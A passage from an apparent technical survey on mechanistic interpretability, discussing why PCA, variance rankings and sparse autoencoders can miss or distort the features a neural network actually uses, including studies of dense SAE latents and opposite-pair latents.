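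| Direction | Share of variance | Cosine with $\mathbf{v}$ | What it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 72% | 0 | $x$, including its sign |
| Second principal component | 25% | 0.80 | size of $x$, ignoring its sign |
| Readout direction $\mathbf{v}$ | 16% | 1 | $x^2$ |

Directional density also fails to identify the one direction that the network reads. That direction, $\mathbf{v}$, weights both groups of neurons equally, but a positive $x$ activates only the first group and a negative $x$ only the second. Every activation vector is therefore at least 54 degrees from $\mathbf{v}$.

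Chughtai and Bushnaq had not run the experiment, but two readers did. One reported that the second principal component came fairly close to $x^2$ but didn't give a useful account of the network. The other also found two dominant components and pointed out that gradients identify the right direction. The gradient of $y$ with respect to the activations is $\mathbf{v}$ on every input. The gradient of the squared error $(y - x^2)^2$ is $2(y - x^2)\,\mathbf{v}$, which is always a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$. Applying PCA to these gradients would return the readout direction.

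Chughtai and Bushnaq raise the objection that a network with a single output hardly needs gradients, since its output weights can be read directly. They respond with a larger network. Its layer has 40,000 neurons and computes 80,000 functions, each of which needs ten neurons and depends on an input that is rarely active. The layer writes its results to a 10,000-dimensional residual stream, the running vector that a language model's layers read from and add to. Each neuron helps compute 20 functions on average. If the neurons are assigned at random, only about one pair of functions in 400 shares a neuron, and interference stays low as long as few functions are active together.

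Let $\mathbf{v}_f$ be the readout weights of function $f$ and $\mathbf{d}_f$ the direction in the residual stream to which the layer writes its result. The layer's output weights form the matrix

$$W_{\mathrm{out}} = \sum_{f=1}^{80{,}000} \mathbf{d}_f\,\mathbf{v}_f^{\top}$$

The gradient of any one output entry now mixes a great many readout directions. PCA on such gradients could find the part of activation space that later layers can read, which has at most 10,000 dimensions, but it could not separate the 80,000 readouts within it. Separating them would require a further assumption, such as that each function uses few neurons.

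An SAE would have even more trouble. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect its latents to cluster around the ten-dimensional subspaces of the individual functions but not to line up with the readout directions. These latents could look like real features, because each would tend to respond to inputs for one task. The error would show up mainly in their tangled connections to the next layer.

Many functions, including simple logical ones, take more than one neuron to compute and leave by-products, as in this example. It is less clear that trained networks pack functions together as tightly as the example does. The example draws on Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition*, which sketched a way to compress many small networks into a large one and concluded that the number that fit depends on their total parameter count. Some of its mathematics turned out to be wrong. According to *Circuits in Superposition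 2*, errors in the original design grew too much over several layers, and a modified design fixes this.

*Rotations in Superposition* tested the modified design by setting a network's weights by hand. For $T$ small networks of width $d$ inside a large network of width $D$, the design worked when $T(d/D)^2$ was below 0.004. This limit allowed little superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. The value for the layer with 80,000 functions is 0.005, slightly above the limit, although the hand-built network performed a different task. *Compressed Computation* (2025) observes that theoretical designs of this kind generally rely on sparse weights, most of which are at or near zero. These results make a layer like Apollo Research's plausible as a design, but they are not evidence that training produces one.

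### Features that do not add up to the activation vector

In all four examples, one could in principle write the activation vectors in terms of the network's own variables, and the difficulty lies in finding them. Bushnaq has argued separately that a network's features need not form a dictionary for its activation vectors at all. He separates three assumptions that interpretability researchers often make together:

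1. Each feature is a single number.
2. A later layer can read that number, at least approximately, as the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction.
3. The activation vector is the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value.

Bushnaq gives a counterexample to the common view among researchers that the third assumption follows from the other two. In it, a language model has features for a thousand animals, which it stores in a 50-dimensional part of its activation space. Fifty directions in the same space represent attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal's direction is a particular mixture of the attribute directions, but the thousand directions are far enough apart for a later layer to distinguish the animals when few are active.

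Some of the model's circuits read the animal directions, for example to recall facts about elephants. Others read attributes, and might connect furry animals with allergies or use the size direction for houses or economies. The model therefore computes with all 1,050 variables, both animals and attributes, and they satisfy the first two assumptions.

The third assumption fails because the animals and the attributes each account for the whole activation vector. A two-dimensional version shows the arithmetic. Let the axes be size and furriness, and let "bear" be the direction (0.8, 0.6). When the model processes a bear, the activation vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the circuits read 1 for bear, 0.8 for size and 0.6 for furriness. Multiplying each direction by its value and adding the results gives

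$$1\,(0.8,\,0.6) + 0.8\,(1,\,0) + 0.6\,(0,\,1) = (1.6,\,1.2)$$

which is twice the activation vector.

Halving all the coefficients would correct the sum, but the coefficients would no longer equal the values that the circuits read. In a causal graph built from this dictionary, a circuit that reads "elephant" would receive half of its input from the elephant entry and half from the fifty attributes. Using only the animals as entries simplifies the elephant circuit but gives a circuit that reads size a thousand small connections, while using only the attributes simplifies the size circuit but gives the elephant circuit fifty.

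One critic replied that in this model an elephant is just a set of attributes that often occur together. The critic argued that the attributes are the real features, because an elephant and a rabbit with the same attributes would have the same activation vector. Bushnaq answered that the model still has circuits that read the elephant direction in particular, and that a graph of attributes would obscure them just as a graph of neurons would. He also offered a version in which the animals have 50 more dimensions for positions unrelated to their attributes. He expected the same problem there but had not checked carefully.

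Bushnaq guesses that this property is common, since separate circuits have no obvious reason to share one set of directions, but he doesn't present a trained network that has it. If he is right, Apollo Research's definition of model features also needs revision, because every way of decomposing the activation vectors in the animal example complicates some part of the causal graph. He proposes decomposing the weights into circuits first and then looking at which directions those circuits read and write.

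### The debate beneath the post

Commenters disagreed about how much the four failures mattered. One thought that checking which features affect the output would largely solve the problem of unused structure. This check works for variables that have no effect, so in the ten-neuron network it would rightly discard the first principal component. But it would keep the second, because a step along that component changes the output 80% as much as an equal step along $\mathbf{v}$. The check can remove candidate features from a list, but it can't supply the right direction if the list lacks it.

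The same commenter saw little harm in a breakdown that differs from the network's own. He argued that people need to translate the network's variables into human concepts anyway, and that they should be able to work out the effect of red from the effects of "red square" and "red circle" together. Apollo Research answered that this defence would apply equally well to the raw neurons, since they reproduce the activation vectors perfectly, which SAEs do not, and every feature stored as a direction is a combination of them. The commenter replied that people can't tell which concepts are present from a list of neuron activations. He thought they might be able to from SAE latents, though he was often skeptical that they can.

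His reply is reasonable for describing data that researchers already have, but weaker for monitoring new inputs. Suppose red, blue and the shapes all have perpendicular directions of equal strength. A red triangle then has the same component along the "red square" latent as a blue square does, so a threshold that keeps the latent inactive for blue squares also keeps it inactive for red triangles. The same is true of the "red circle" latent and blue circles. A monitor built from the two latents would therefore miss a red triangle that the network's own color readout would detect.

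Commenters also suggested reconstructing the network's features from how later layers use the latents. Apollo Research considers this a concession to the post's argument, because the post objects only to decomposing layers in isolation. Chughtai and Bushnaq favor using information from other layers or from the weights, but doubt that any public method, in its basic form, handles all four examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the same limitation of dictionary learning, which decomposes activations rather than the mechanisms that act on them.

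Another commenter defended activations by arguing that we can't judge the safety of a classifier that separates A from B, even if we know all its weights, unless we also know what A and B are. The same weights could be safe on one kind of data and unsafe on another. This is a good reason to keep studying the data even if the weights determine which variables the network uses.

The most direct challenge was to the word "doomed". A commenter pointed out that researchers could decompose each layer separately, then merge, adjust or discard features as they worked out the circuits. The first decomposition would only need to be a large step in the right direction, and he saw nothing in the post that ruled this out. According to the reply, the post indeed contained no knockdown argument, which was why its title used "may be". The commenter wanted to see layer-by-layer analysis tested on toy networks,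 where researchers could compare the results with a fully understood mechanism.

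## Trained networks that use two features equally but represent them unequally

Apollo Research's four networks are thought experiments, so they don't show whether ordinary training leads to the same mismatch. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks on tasks simple enough that they knew which features each network had to compute. They found that two features can have the same role in a network even though one accounts for ten times as much of a layer's variance as the other.

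### One layer, two answers

The basic network receives a list of several dozen bits and gives two yes-or-no answers. The easy answer is the value of one bit. The hard answer is whether the number of 1s among four other bits is odd. None of those four bits helps predict the answer by itself, because flipping any of them reverses the answer. The remaining bits are noise. The two answers are statistically independent and have separate outputs.

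The network has four hidden layers, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 neurons. After training on 4,096 examples, it gave both answers with perfect accuracy on new examples. Lampinen and colleagues studied the last hidden layer, whose 64 activations are combined in a weighted sum to produce each output. The two features have equivalent roles at this point, since each determines one output.

To measure how strongly the layer represents a feature, they used linear regression to predict each activation vector from the feature's value alone. The feature's share of the variance is the fraction of the variance in the activations that this regression explains.

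For a yes-or-no feature, the best prediction is the average activation vector of the inputs with that answer. Let $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ be the difference between the "yes" and "no" averages and $p$ the share of inputs for which the answer is yes. The feature then accounts for a variance of

$$p(1-p)\,\|\boldsymbol{\Delta}\|^2$$

In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for around 5%. Both answers are yes half the time, so this tenfold gap means that $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ is about 3.2 times as long for the easy feature. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving.

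### Why equal use allows unequal variance

Each output has the form $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$, so changing a feature from no to yes changes its output by $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ on average. If $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ becomes $k$ times shorter and $\mathbf{w}$ becomes $k$ times longer, the effect on the output stays the same while the feature's variance falls by a factor of $k^2$. Judging a feature's effect on the output therefore requires the readout weights as well as the variance, as with the network that computes $x^2$. In this network, readout weights 3.2 times as long would make up for the hard feature's smaller share of the variance.

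Lampinen and colleagues tested both directions by adding positive and negative multiples of $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ to the activation vectors. A large enough step along the easy feature's direction flipped every easy answer and no hard ones. Steps along the hard feature's direction flipped every hard answer, and only extremely large steps flipped any easy ones. The hard answers flipped after smaller steps than the easy answers did. Both features are therefore model features, and the output is more sensitive to the hard feature, which has less variance.

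This experiment was possible because the researchers already knew which features to test. They did not have to find candidates with a method such as PCA, which might have missed the hard feature. The 2025 follow-up adds that a strong push on one feature can overwhelm another's contribution, so researchers may think they have found the only mechanism behind a behavior.

Giving every direction equal weight, regardless of its variance, would not solve the problem either. The network has only two outputs, so at most two of the layer's 64 dimensions can affect them. Most of the variation in the other dimensions is irrelevant to the outputs, and equal weighting would amplify it.

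### What changes a feature's share

Properties other than complexity also affected the variance. The table lists the main comparisons. The transformers in the table have an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces the answers one after another.

| Property | Comparison | Larger share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | one bit or the parity of four bits | the simpler feature |
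| Order of learning | hard feature trained first | still the easy feature, by a smaller margin |
| Prevalence | answer is yes in 50% or 10% of examples | the more common feature |
| Position | earlier or later answer from a transformer | the earlier answer, in the decoder |
| Number of possible answers | which noun a sentence contains, or whether it is plural | the noun's identity, in the decoder |

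Lampinen and colleagues attribute the effect of complexity partly to the order of learning. Before the network is trained, a linear classifier can already decode the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy, which gives this feature a head start. When they trained the network on the hard feature first, that feature initially had more variance, but the easy one overtook it soon after the network began training on the easy feature too.

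They trace the rest to the number of ways a network can compute a complex feature. To tell whether exactly one of two bits is 1, for example, a network can check that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1. It can also detect "only the first bit is 1" and "only the second bit is 1" separately, then combine the results. These methods produce different intermediate values, which spread the variance over more directions.

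The researchers counted this scattered variance by predicting the activation vectors from all 16 patterns of the four hard bits instead of from the final answer. The gap remained large when the network learned both features together. When it learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished and in some cases slightly reversed. But this measure also counts intermediate results that the output layer does not read, like the by-products in the network that computes $x^2$. The result therefore shows that the layer can devote as much variance to the hard feature's inputs as to the easy feature, but not that this variance lies along the direction that gives the answer.

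To explain the effect of prevalence, the researchers suggest that common features receive more training updates and so are learned earlier. Part of the effect follows from the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a feature present half the time and 0.09 for one present 10% of the time. Even if $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ were equally long for both, the rarer feature would account for only 36% as much variance.

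Easier features don't always get more variance. Among image networks trained to name an object's color, shape and texture, standard convolutional networks gave the most variance to color, the easiest feature. Residual networks, which add each block's input to its output, favored shape even though they too learned color first. Adding two irrelevant objects to the images shifted the residual networks back toward color and texture. In the bit task, some networks slightly favored the hard feature when trained with the common Adam algorithm and a moderate amount of dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that simple features always have inflated variance.

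### What common methods would find

A researcher who had only the two-answer network's activation vectors and plotted their first two principal components would see two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and little sign of the hard feature. They might conclude that the network computes something very simple. In one network, keeping only these two components preserved perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

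PCA does reveal the hard feature if the researcher looks beyond the first two components, because it appears along the third of 64. If the two features account for about 55% of the variance, the other 62 dimensions average about 0.7% each, so the hard feature's 5% still stands out. But each additional easy feature pushed the hard one back by one component, so with four easy features it appeared along the sixth. Lampinen and colleagues expect that with hundreds or thousands of features, some complex but important ones would disappear from PCA plots.

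Comparisons between networks can also mislead. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) measures the distance between a network's representations of each pair of inputs, then correlates these distances with another network's. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, had already found that networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked most similar to networks that used only the easy one.

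A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions and there is no other variation. The squared distance between two inputs then rises by 10 units if their easy answers differ and by 1 if their hard answers differ. These squared distances correlate at 0.995 with those of a network that represents only the easy feature, and at 0.10 with those of one that represents only the hard feature. In the real experiments, two networks that computed the same kind of hard feature could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features.

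Lampinen and colleagues did not train SAEs on these layers, but they expect a similar bias, for the same reason that SAEs miss rare features. Leaving out the hard feature would lower the explained variance by only about 5 percentage points. With enough latents, an SAE would probably include the feature, because few other directions in the layer have as much variance.

The sparsity penalty adds a second bias, against variation spread over many directions. Suppose the latents are perpendicular and the penalty is $\alpha$ times the sum of the coefficients, as before. The best coefficient for each latent is the component along its direction minus $\alpha/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a single component of 1 becomes 0.8. A hundred components of 0.1 have the same total squared length, but they all become zero.

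*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that a sparse autoencoder with an idealized decoder and a perfect dictionary keeps a stable cue, such as the word "wait" in a model's written reasoning, and suppresses the more varied activity that accompanies it. In the two-answer network, this would mainly affect the scattered intermediate results, because the final hard answer has its own direction.

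TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but variance affects which of their latents get used. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined Evo 1, a model of DNA sequences. Even after the researchers subtracted the average activation vector, 71% of the latents never ranked among the $k$ largest. Inputs to the latents that were used had a median variance 2.9 times that of inputs to the unused ones. Some low-variance latents were still used because they responded strongly when the dominant ones did not.

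### Variance is not density

These experiments measure variance, which differs from directional density. A feature that is active on only 1% of inputs, and never alongside another feature, may account for very little variance, yet its activation vectors form a ray that a clustering method could find. Low variance therefore doesn't imply low density relative to a Gaussian baseline.

In the two-answer network, both features have a value on every input, so each activation vector combines them. After the average activation is subtracted, a typical vector has a cosine of about 0.71 with the easy feature's direction and 0.22 with the hard feature's, and neither direction is dense at a threshold of 0.99. But the output layer can separate the hard feature's two values perfectly, so the activations contain a pattern that PCA largely fails to capture. The pattern was easier to see with t-SNE, a visualization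 method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, but it became hard to recognize without labels once the network had four easy features. The main result is a strong argument against ranking features by variance and a weaker one against looking for structure in activations at all.

The experiments were designed to give the two features equal roles, which may be unusual in other networks. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues studied 10,000 features of an image classifier trained on ImageNet. According to Lampinen and colleagues, simpler features tended to matter more to that network's decisions, though complex ones still contributed. Variance could therefore be a better guide to importance in ordinary networks than in those designed to weight two features equally.

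Unequal representation can even influence what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the layer's activation vectors, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. If later layers of a network behave the same way during training, the network will tend to use strongly represented features for more purposes. Bakhtiari (2024), discussing the paper from a neuroscience perspective, notes that the cortex also represents features unevenly, with more neurons for horizontal and vertical lines than for other orientations.

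The 2025 follow-up gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme case in which activation patterns would reveal almost nothing about the computation. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the computation is systematic even though its intermediate values look meaningless. It is too slow for many practical uses, which may be a clue to why trained networks usually have simpler representations.

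### Tests in language models

Nobody has a complete list of the features a language model computes, so researchers can't repeat the experiment in language models with features of known and equal importance. They can still test whether the directions with the most variance are the ones the model needs.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after the third block of layers. Keeping only the top 8 preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity to 3,441, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3,441 equally likely tokens. In the larger model Mistral, the 128 directions with the most variance had only 4% overlap with the 128 whose activity correlated most with a later block's output.

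The GPT-2 result shows that the model depends on some of the remaining 5% of the variance, but the top directions could still be important. The paper's explanation is weaker than its measurements. The paper defines a direction's importance as variance times sensitivity, reports that sensitivity is roughly the same in every direction, and concludes that importance is widely distributed. But if sensitivity is roughly constant, importance is roughly proportional to variance, so it is concentrated in the same directions.

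*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) makes a stronger claim based on six models from three families. Predicting the next token required 70–90% of the residual stream's dimensions, and the distribution of variance did not predict this number. Where variance was concentrated, intervening on the highest-variance directions had no effect. This is hard to reconcile with the finding above that the dominant component in many models helps steer attention. Both findings could be true if that component matters only for certain tokens, or only when it changes a lot.

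Measuring importance by removing latents doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Delisle and Tan ranked SAE latents by how much damage removing them caused. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second SAE trained on the same model, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Each SAE reconstructed the dominant component from a different, largely arbitrary set of latents, and removing any of those latents did a lot of damage. When Delisle and Tan trained the SAEs without that component, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

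Even at the output, the distance between two sets of token scores can be a poor measure of how much the predictions differ. Adding the same number to every token's score changes the scores but leaves all the predicted probabilities the same. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) studied the matrix that converts a model's final activation vector into scores. The directions that this matrix amplifies least had a disproportionate effect on the probabilities and carried much of the difference between the leading candidate tokens. This result concerns weights rather than variance, but it suggests that researchers should measure a direction's importance by its effect on the prediction.

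*From Stories to Features* (2026), by contrast, suggests that variance is at least partly related to how a model processes its activations. The paper measured gain, meaning how strongly a language model's feedforward layers amplify or counteract small changes, along about 1,000 directions at each of several depths. Directions with more variance had higher gain. Concept directions, derived from differences between average activation vectors, had more variance than random directions and began to be amplified at earlier depths. The relationship between variance and gain is a correlation, and amplifying a direction is not the same as using it for a prediction.

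## Dictionary entries that fire on much of the text

Besides ranking directions by variance, researchers can look at how often each SAE latent fires. Most latents fire on a tiny share of tokens, but some fire on 10% to 50% of them and are called dense for that reason. Dense latents are puzzling because SAE training is meant to produce latents that rarely fire.

Dense latents are also hard to interpret from the text they fire on, which led many researchers to suspect that they were by-products of training. The interpretability company Goodfire wrote in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* that it had avoided TopK and JumpReLU SAEs partly because they seemed to contain some very high-frequency features.

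The usual sparsity constraint does not exclude such latents. If latent $i$ fires on a share $p_i$ of tokens, the average number of active latents is

$$L_0 = \sum_i p_i$$

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that a penalty on L0 therefore depends on the average firing frequency and ignores the spread. One latent that fires on 30% of tokens costs as much as 300 latents that each fire on 0.1%. If the frequent latent reduces the reconstruction error more, training keeps it. They added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, which gives a penalty of the form

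$$\sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the frequency above which the new term dominates. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, this removed most of the dense ones at a modest cost in reconstruction.

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether penalizing dense latents had improved the dictionary. The dense latents might have been meaningful, or the penalty might have split each one into several latents that fired less often but were just as hard to interpret. A commenter on their write-up, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, suggested that dense latents could be the axes of a subspace that is active most of the time. If so, splitting them would make the dictionary match the model's own features less closely.

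### Deleting the subspace and retraining

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether dense latents are training artefacts. They called a latent dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens. Most of their analysis used the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 latents per layer. For the main experiment, they trained their own TopK SAEs on activation vectors from the model's last layer, using a billion tokens of web text.

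Researchers first found the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents. They then removed each activation vector's component in that subspace and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, far fewer than the original or the control. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not remove dense latents, as their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

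Dense latents therefore reflect something in the activation vectors. The control removed the same number of latents but may not have removed the same amount of variance, and that could explain part of the difference.

The researchers deleted the subspace from the SAE's training data, not from the running model, so the experiment does not show that the model uses the subspace. In the two-activation example near the start, the SAE used both of its latents for $x_1$, which the network did not use. Each latent fired on half of the inputs, and an SAE retrained on data without $x_1$ would learn neither.

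### Latents in opposite pairs

Like the two latents in that example, most dense latents have a partner that points almost exactly the other way. Sun and colleagues measured this with the score

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\; \cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the encoder and decoder directions of latent $i$. If both cosines are close to −1, their product is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers found no such duplicates. Most dense latents, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens, scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 small and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

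A standard SAE's coefficients cannot be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a variable that takes both positive and negative values. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives sentiment as an example and proposes an SAE that keeps the coefficients with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so one latent can represent both ends of the scale.

Opposite directions can also belong to two separate features. Elhage and colleagues' toy network stored some sparse features as opposite directions to save space. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an SAE that gave two such features a single latent, which lay along their shared line but fired for only one of them. Matching by absolute cosine similarity would count both features as recovered. We therefore cannot infer how many variables the network stores along a line from the number of latents there.

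### What the dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six classes, but the evidence that the model uses them varies a great deal.

| Class | What the latents appear to represent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | correlation |
| Context binding | the current topic | intervention on the model |
| Nullspace | how uncertain the next prediction is | intervention on the model, for some latents |
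| Alphabet | first letter of the next token | decoder weights |
| Meaningful word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | correlation |
| First principal component | the direction of greatest variance | cosine similarity |

The nullspace latents have the clearest mechanism. Sun and colleagues looked for latents with more than 20% of their encoder weight in the ten directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least when it produces the token scores. Only about 0.4% of the last layer's latents qualified, but three quarters of these were dense and made up 40% of that layer's dense latents.

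These directions barely affect the scores directly, but they can act through RMSNorm, a step that divides the activation vector by its root-mean-square size before the unembedding. Let $\mathbf{n}$ be the part of the vector that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ ignores and $\mathbf{r}$ the perpendicular remainder. Leaving aside RMSNorm's learned weights, the scores in a space of $D$ dimensions are

$$\frac{W_U\,\mathbf{r}}{\sqrt{(\|\mathbf{r}\|^2+\|\mathbf{n}\|^2)/D}}$$

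A longer $\mathbf{n}$ shrinks all the scores, which makes the predicted probabilities more even and so raises their entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If $\mathbf{n}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ have the same length, removing $\mathbf{n}$ multiplies every score by $\sqrt{2}$.

To test this, the researchers fixed the model's activation along each latent's direction at a constant value. Some nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than 50 randomly chosen latents did. For the pair with the strongest effect, the change shrank substantially when the researchers also froze the RMSNorm divisor, as the mechanism predicts. Other nullspace latents had a negligible effect, so the evidence covers only particular latents.

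Context-binding latents occur mainly in the middle layers and stay active over long stretches of text. Their apparent meaning changes with the document. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other while the model continued a text. A second language model then judged whether the continuation was more like the earlier passages where the first latent was active or those where the second was.

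When steering changed the judgement, the change went in the intended direction 76.5% of the time for one pair and 81.5% for another, compared with about 50% expected by chance. For the best-scoring pairs, the judge rated 2–5% of continuations unclear when comparing them with passages from the same text, but 53–80% when comparing them with passages from other texts. These directions affect the output, but the experiment does not show whether they track whatever the current topic is or represent an abstract property that people find hard to name.

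The researchers identified the alphabet latents from the model's weights. At the last layer, they multiplied each decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and listed the 100 tokens it promoted most and the 100 it suppressed most. For 114 latents, at least 90% of the tokens in one of these lists began with the same character. Only 21 of the 114 were dense, but they made up 20% of the layer's dense latents, which implies about 105 dense latents in total. Because no layers follow, the calculation predicts the latents' direct effect on the output, but it does not measure the effect of ablating them.

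The evidence for position latents is that activation along their directions has a rank correlation of at least 0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. Some paragraph latents kept their pattern when the researchers inserted extra line breaks, which suggests that these latents follow paragraphs rather than formatting. The experiment did not test whether later layers use the position signal.

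The researchers used the parts of speech of about 200,000 tokens to predict when meaningful-word latents fire. Narrower categories predicted firing poorly, so they settled on the broad category of meaningful words, which gave an AUC of about 0.8 for many early-layer latents. For a yes-or-no predictor, AUC is the average of the share of firing tokens and the share of silent tokens classified correctly, and guessing gives 0.5.

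*Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo et al., 2025) reported that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance. The later study found this for only one pair, which lies close to the first principal component. The other dense latents lie mostly outside the top five components. Cosine similarity cannot show whether the pair helps steer attention, as the dominant component does in many models.

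Together the six classes account for less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### Why an optimal dictionary contains opposite pairs

The pairs can also be derived without knowing anything about the language model. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asked what must be true of any dictionary that minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. He left out the encoder and assumed optimal coefficients.

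At an optimum, no small change to the coefficients can lower the loss. One consequence concerns two latents $d$ and $j$ whose directions are separated by an angle $\theta$. If $z_d$ and $z_j$ are their coefficients, then

$$1-\cos\theta \;\leq\; \max_{\text{inputs with } z_d=0}\; \frac{z_j}{\text{average of } z_j}$$

So latent $j$ must sometimes be active while $d$ is off, unless the two point the same way. Suppose a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does. We can then raise or lower the dog coefficient on labrador inputs without making it negative, and one of these changes lowers the loss. The dictionary becomes stable if the dog latent stops firing on labradors. This explains why SAEs often replace a broad category with separate, narrower ones, even if the model represents the broad category.

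Dorrell found no violations of the pairwise condition among 14 million pairs of latents in a GPT-2 small SAE on text like the SAE's training data, but violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The first result is weak support because a single token on which $j$ fires without $d$ can be enough for a pair to pass.

The argument for dense pairs starts with data that vary along only one line. An SAE with plenty of latents and a very small penalty reconstructs the data almost perfectly. If two latents with different directions are active on an input, a single latent pointing from the SAE's offset to that input could reconstruct it with a smaller sum of coefficients. An optimal dictionary can therefore use one latent for each ray from the offset that contains data. A line has only two such rays, so two latents pointing in opposite directions are enough.

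Each coefficient is then the distance from the offset to the data point. The median minimizes the average distance, so the offset goes at the median. If a variable is at its minimum more than half the time, the median is that minimum, all the other values lie on one side of it, and one latent is enough; otherwise the variable needs two latents.

For example, let $x$ be uniform between −1 and 1. With the offset at −1, a single latent could represent every value, but its average coefficient would be 1. With the offset at 0, two opposite latents have average coefficients that add up to 0.5. Dorrell also proved that a cluster of unusually large values would not justify a third latent. In a simulation with ten available latents, only two became active.

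The theory predicts that each member of a pair fires on at most half of the inputs, which fits the 10–50% range that Sun and colleagues cite. But *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports latents that fire on more than 90% of tokens, which the theory doesn't cover. The TopK and JumpReLU SAEs in these studies limit the number of active latents instead of the sum of their coefficients, but a similar pressure probably applies to them. If $x$ follows a standard normal distribution and the SAE leaves out coefficients below 0.5, an offset at the center keeps both latents off on 38% of inputs, while an offset three standard deviations below the center keeps a single latent off on only about 0.6%.

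If the non-negativity rule causes the pairs, allowing negative coefficients should remove them. Dorrell, citing Sun and colleagues, says the pairs disappear in SAEs that rank coefficients by absolute value. However, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that these SAEs reconstructed the activations of a language model and an image model less accurately than TopK SAEs did.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

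Dorrell assumes that the data contain a dense variable and derives how an SAE will represent it. The retraining experiment provides evidence that such variables exist in Gemma's activation vectors. A pair of latents can therefore represent a real variable even though the SAE split it in two.

The directions within the subspace may also come from the SAE. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper that preceded the main study, found that SAEs trained from different random starting points recovered the same dense subspace but different dense latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports a similar pattern for unstable latents, most of which fire rarely. It also includes an artificial example in which the subspace can be recovered but the individual features cannot.

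Dense variables are especially prone to this problem because they are active together on so many inputs, which leaves few of the small, varied combinations that let an SAE identify sparse features. If two independent variables are normally distributed with equal variance, their joint distribution is circular, so every pair of perpendicular axes gives the same average penalty. If both are uniform between −1 and 1, the diagonals give a lower penalty than the true axes, as they did in the toy network with two pairs of features. Here the SAE would recover the right plane, but the penalty would favor two pairs of latents that each mix both variables.

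Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their latents may span the model's dense features without lining up with them. They found that latents that track sentences are hard to distinguish from those that track paragraphs, and suggest that some may combine the two signals. The correlations cannot show which combination, if any, later layers use. The steering and ablation experiments show that changing some directions affects the output, but so would changing a direction that only partly overlaps with one the model uses.

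The nullspace latents are better supported because the unembedding matrix defines their subspace independently of the SAE. But all directions in that subspace have similarly little direct effect on the logits, and RMSNorm's scaling depends only on the total length of the activation vector, so this mechanism gives no reason to prefer one set of axes within the subspace over another.

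## Random networks and random dictionaries as controls

Most latents have no independent reference like the unembedding matrix to check them against. Researchers usually rely on scores instead, such as how well a short description predicts when a latent fires or how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activation vectors. To find out how much a high score proves, one can compute the same score in a control where nothing was learned. For a pass mark on any such score,

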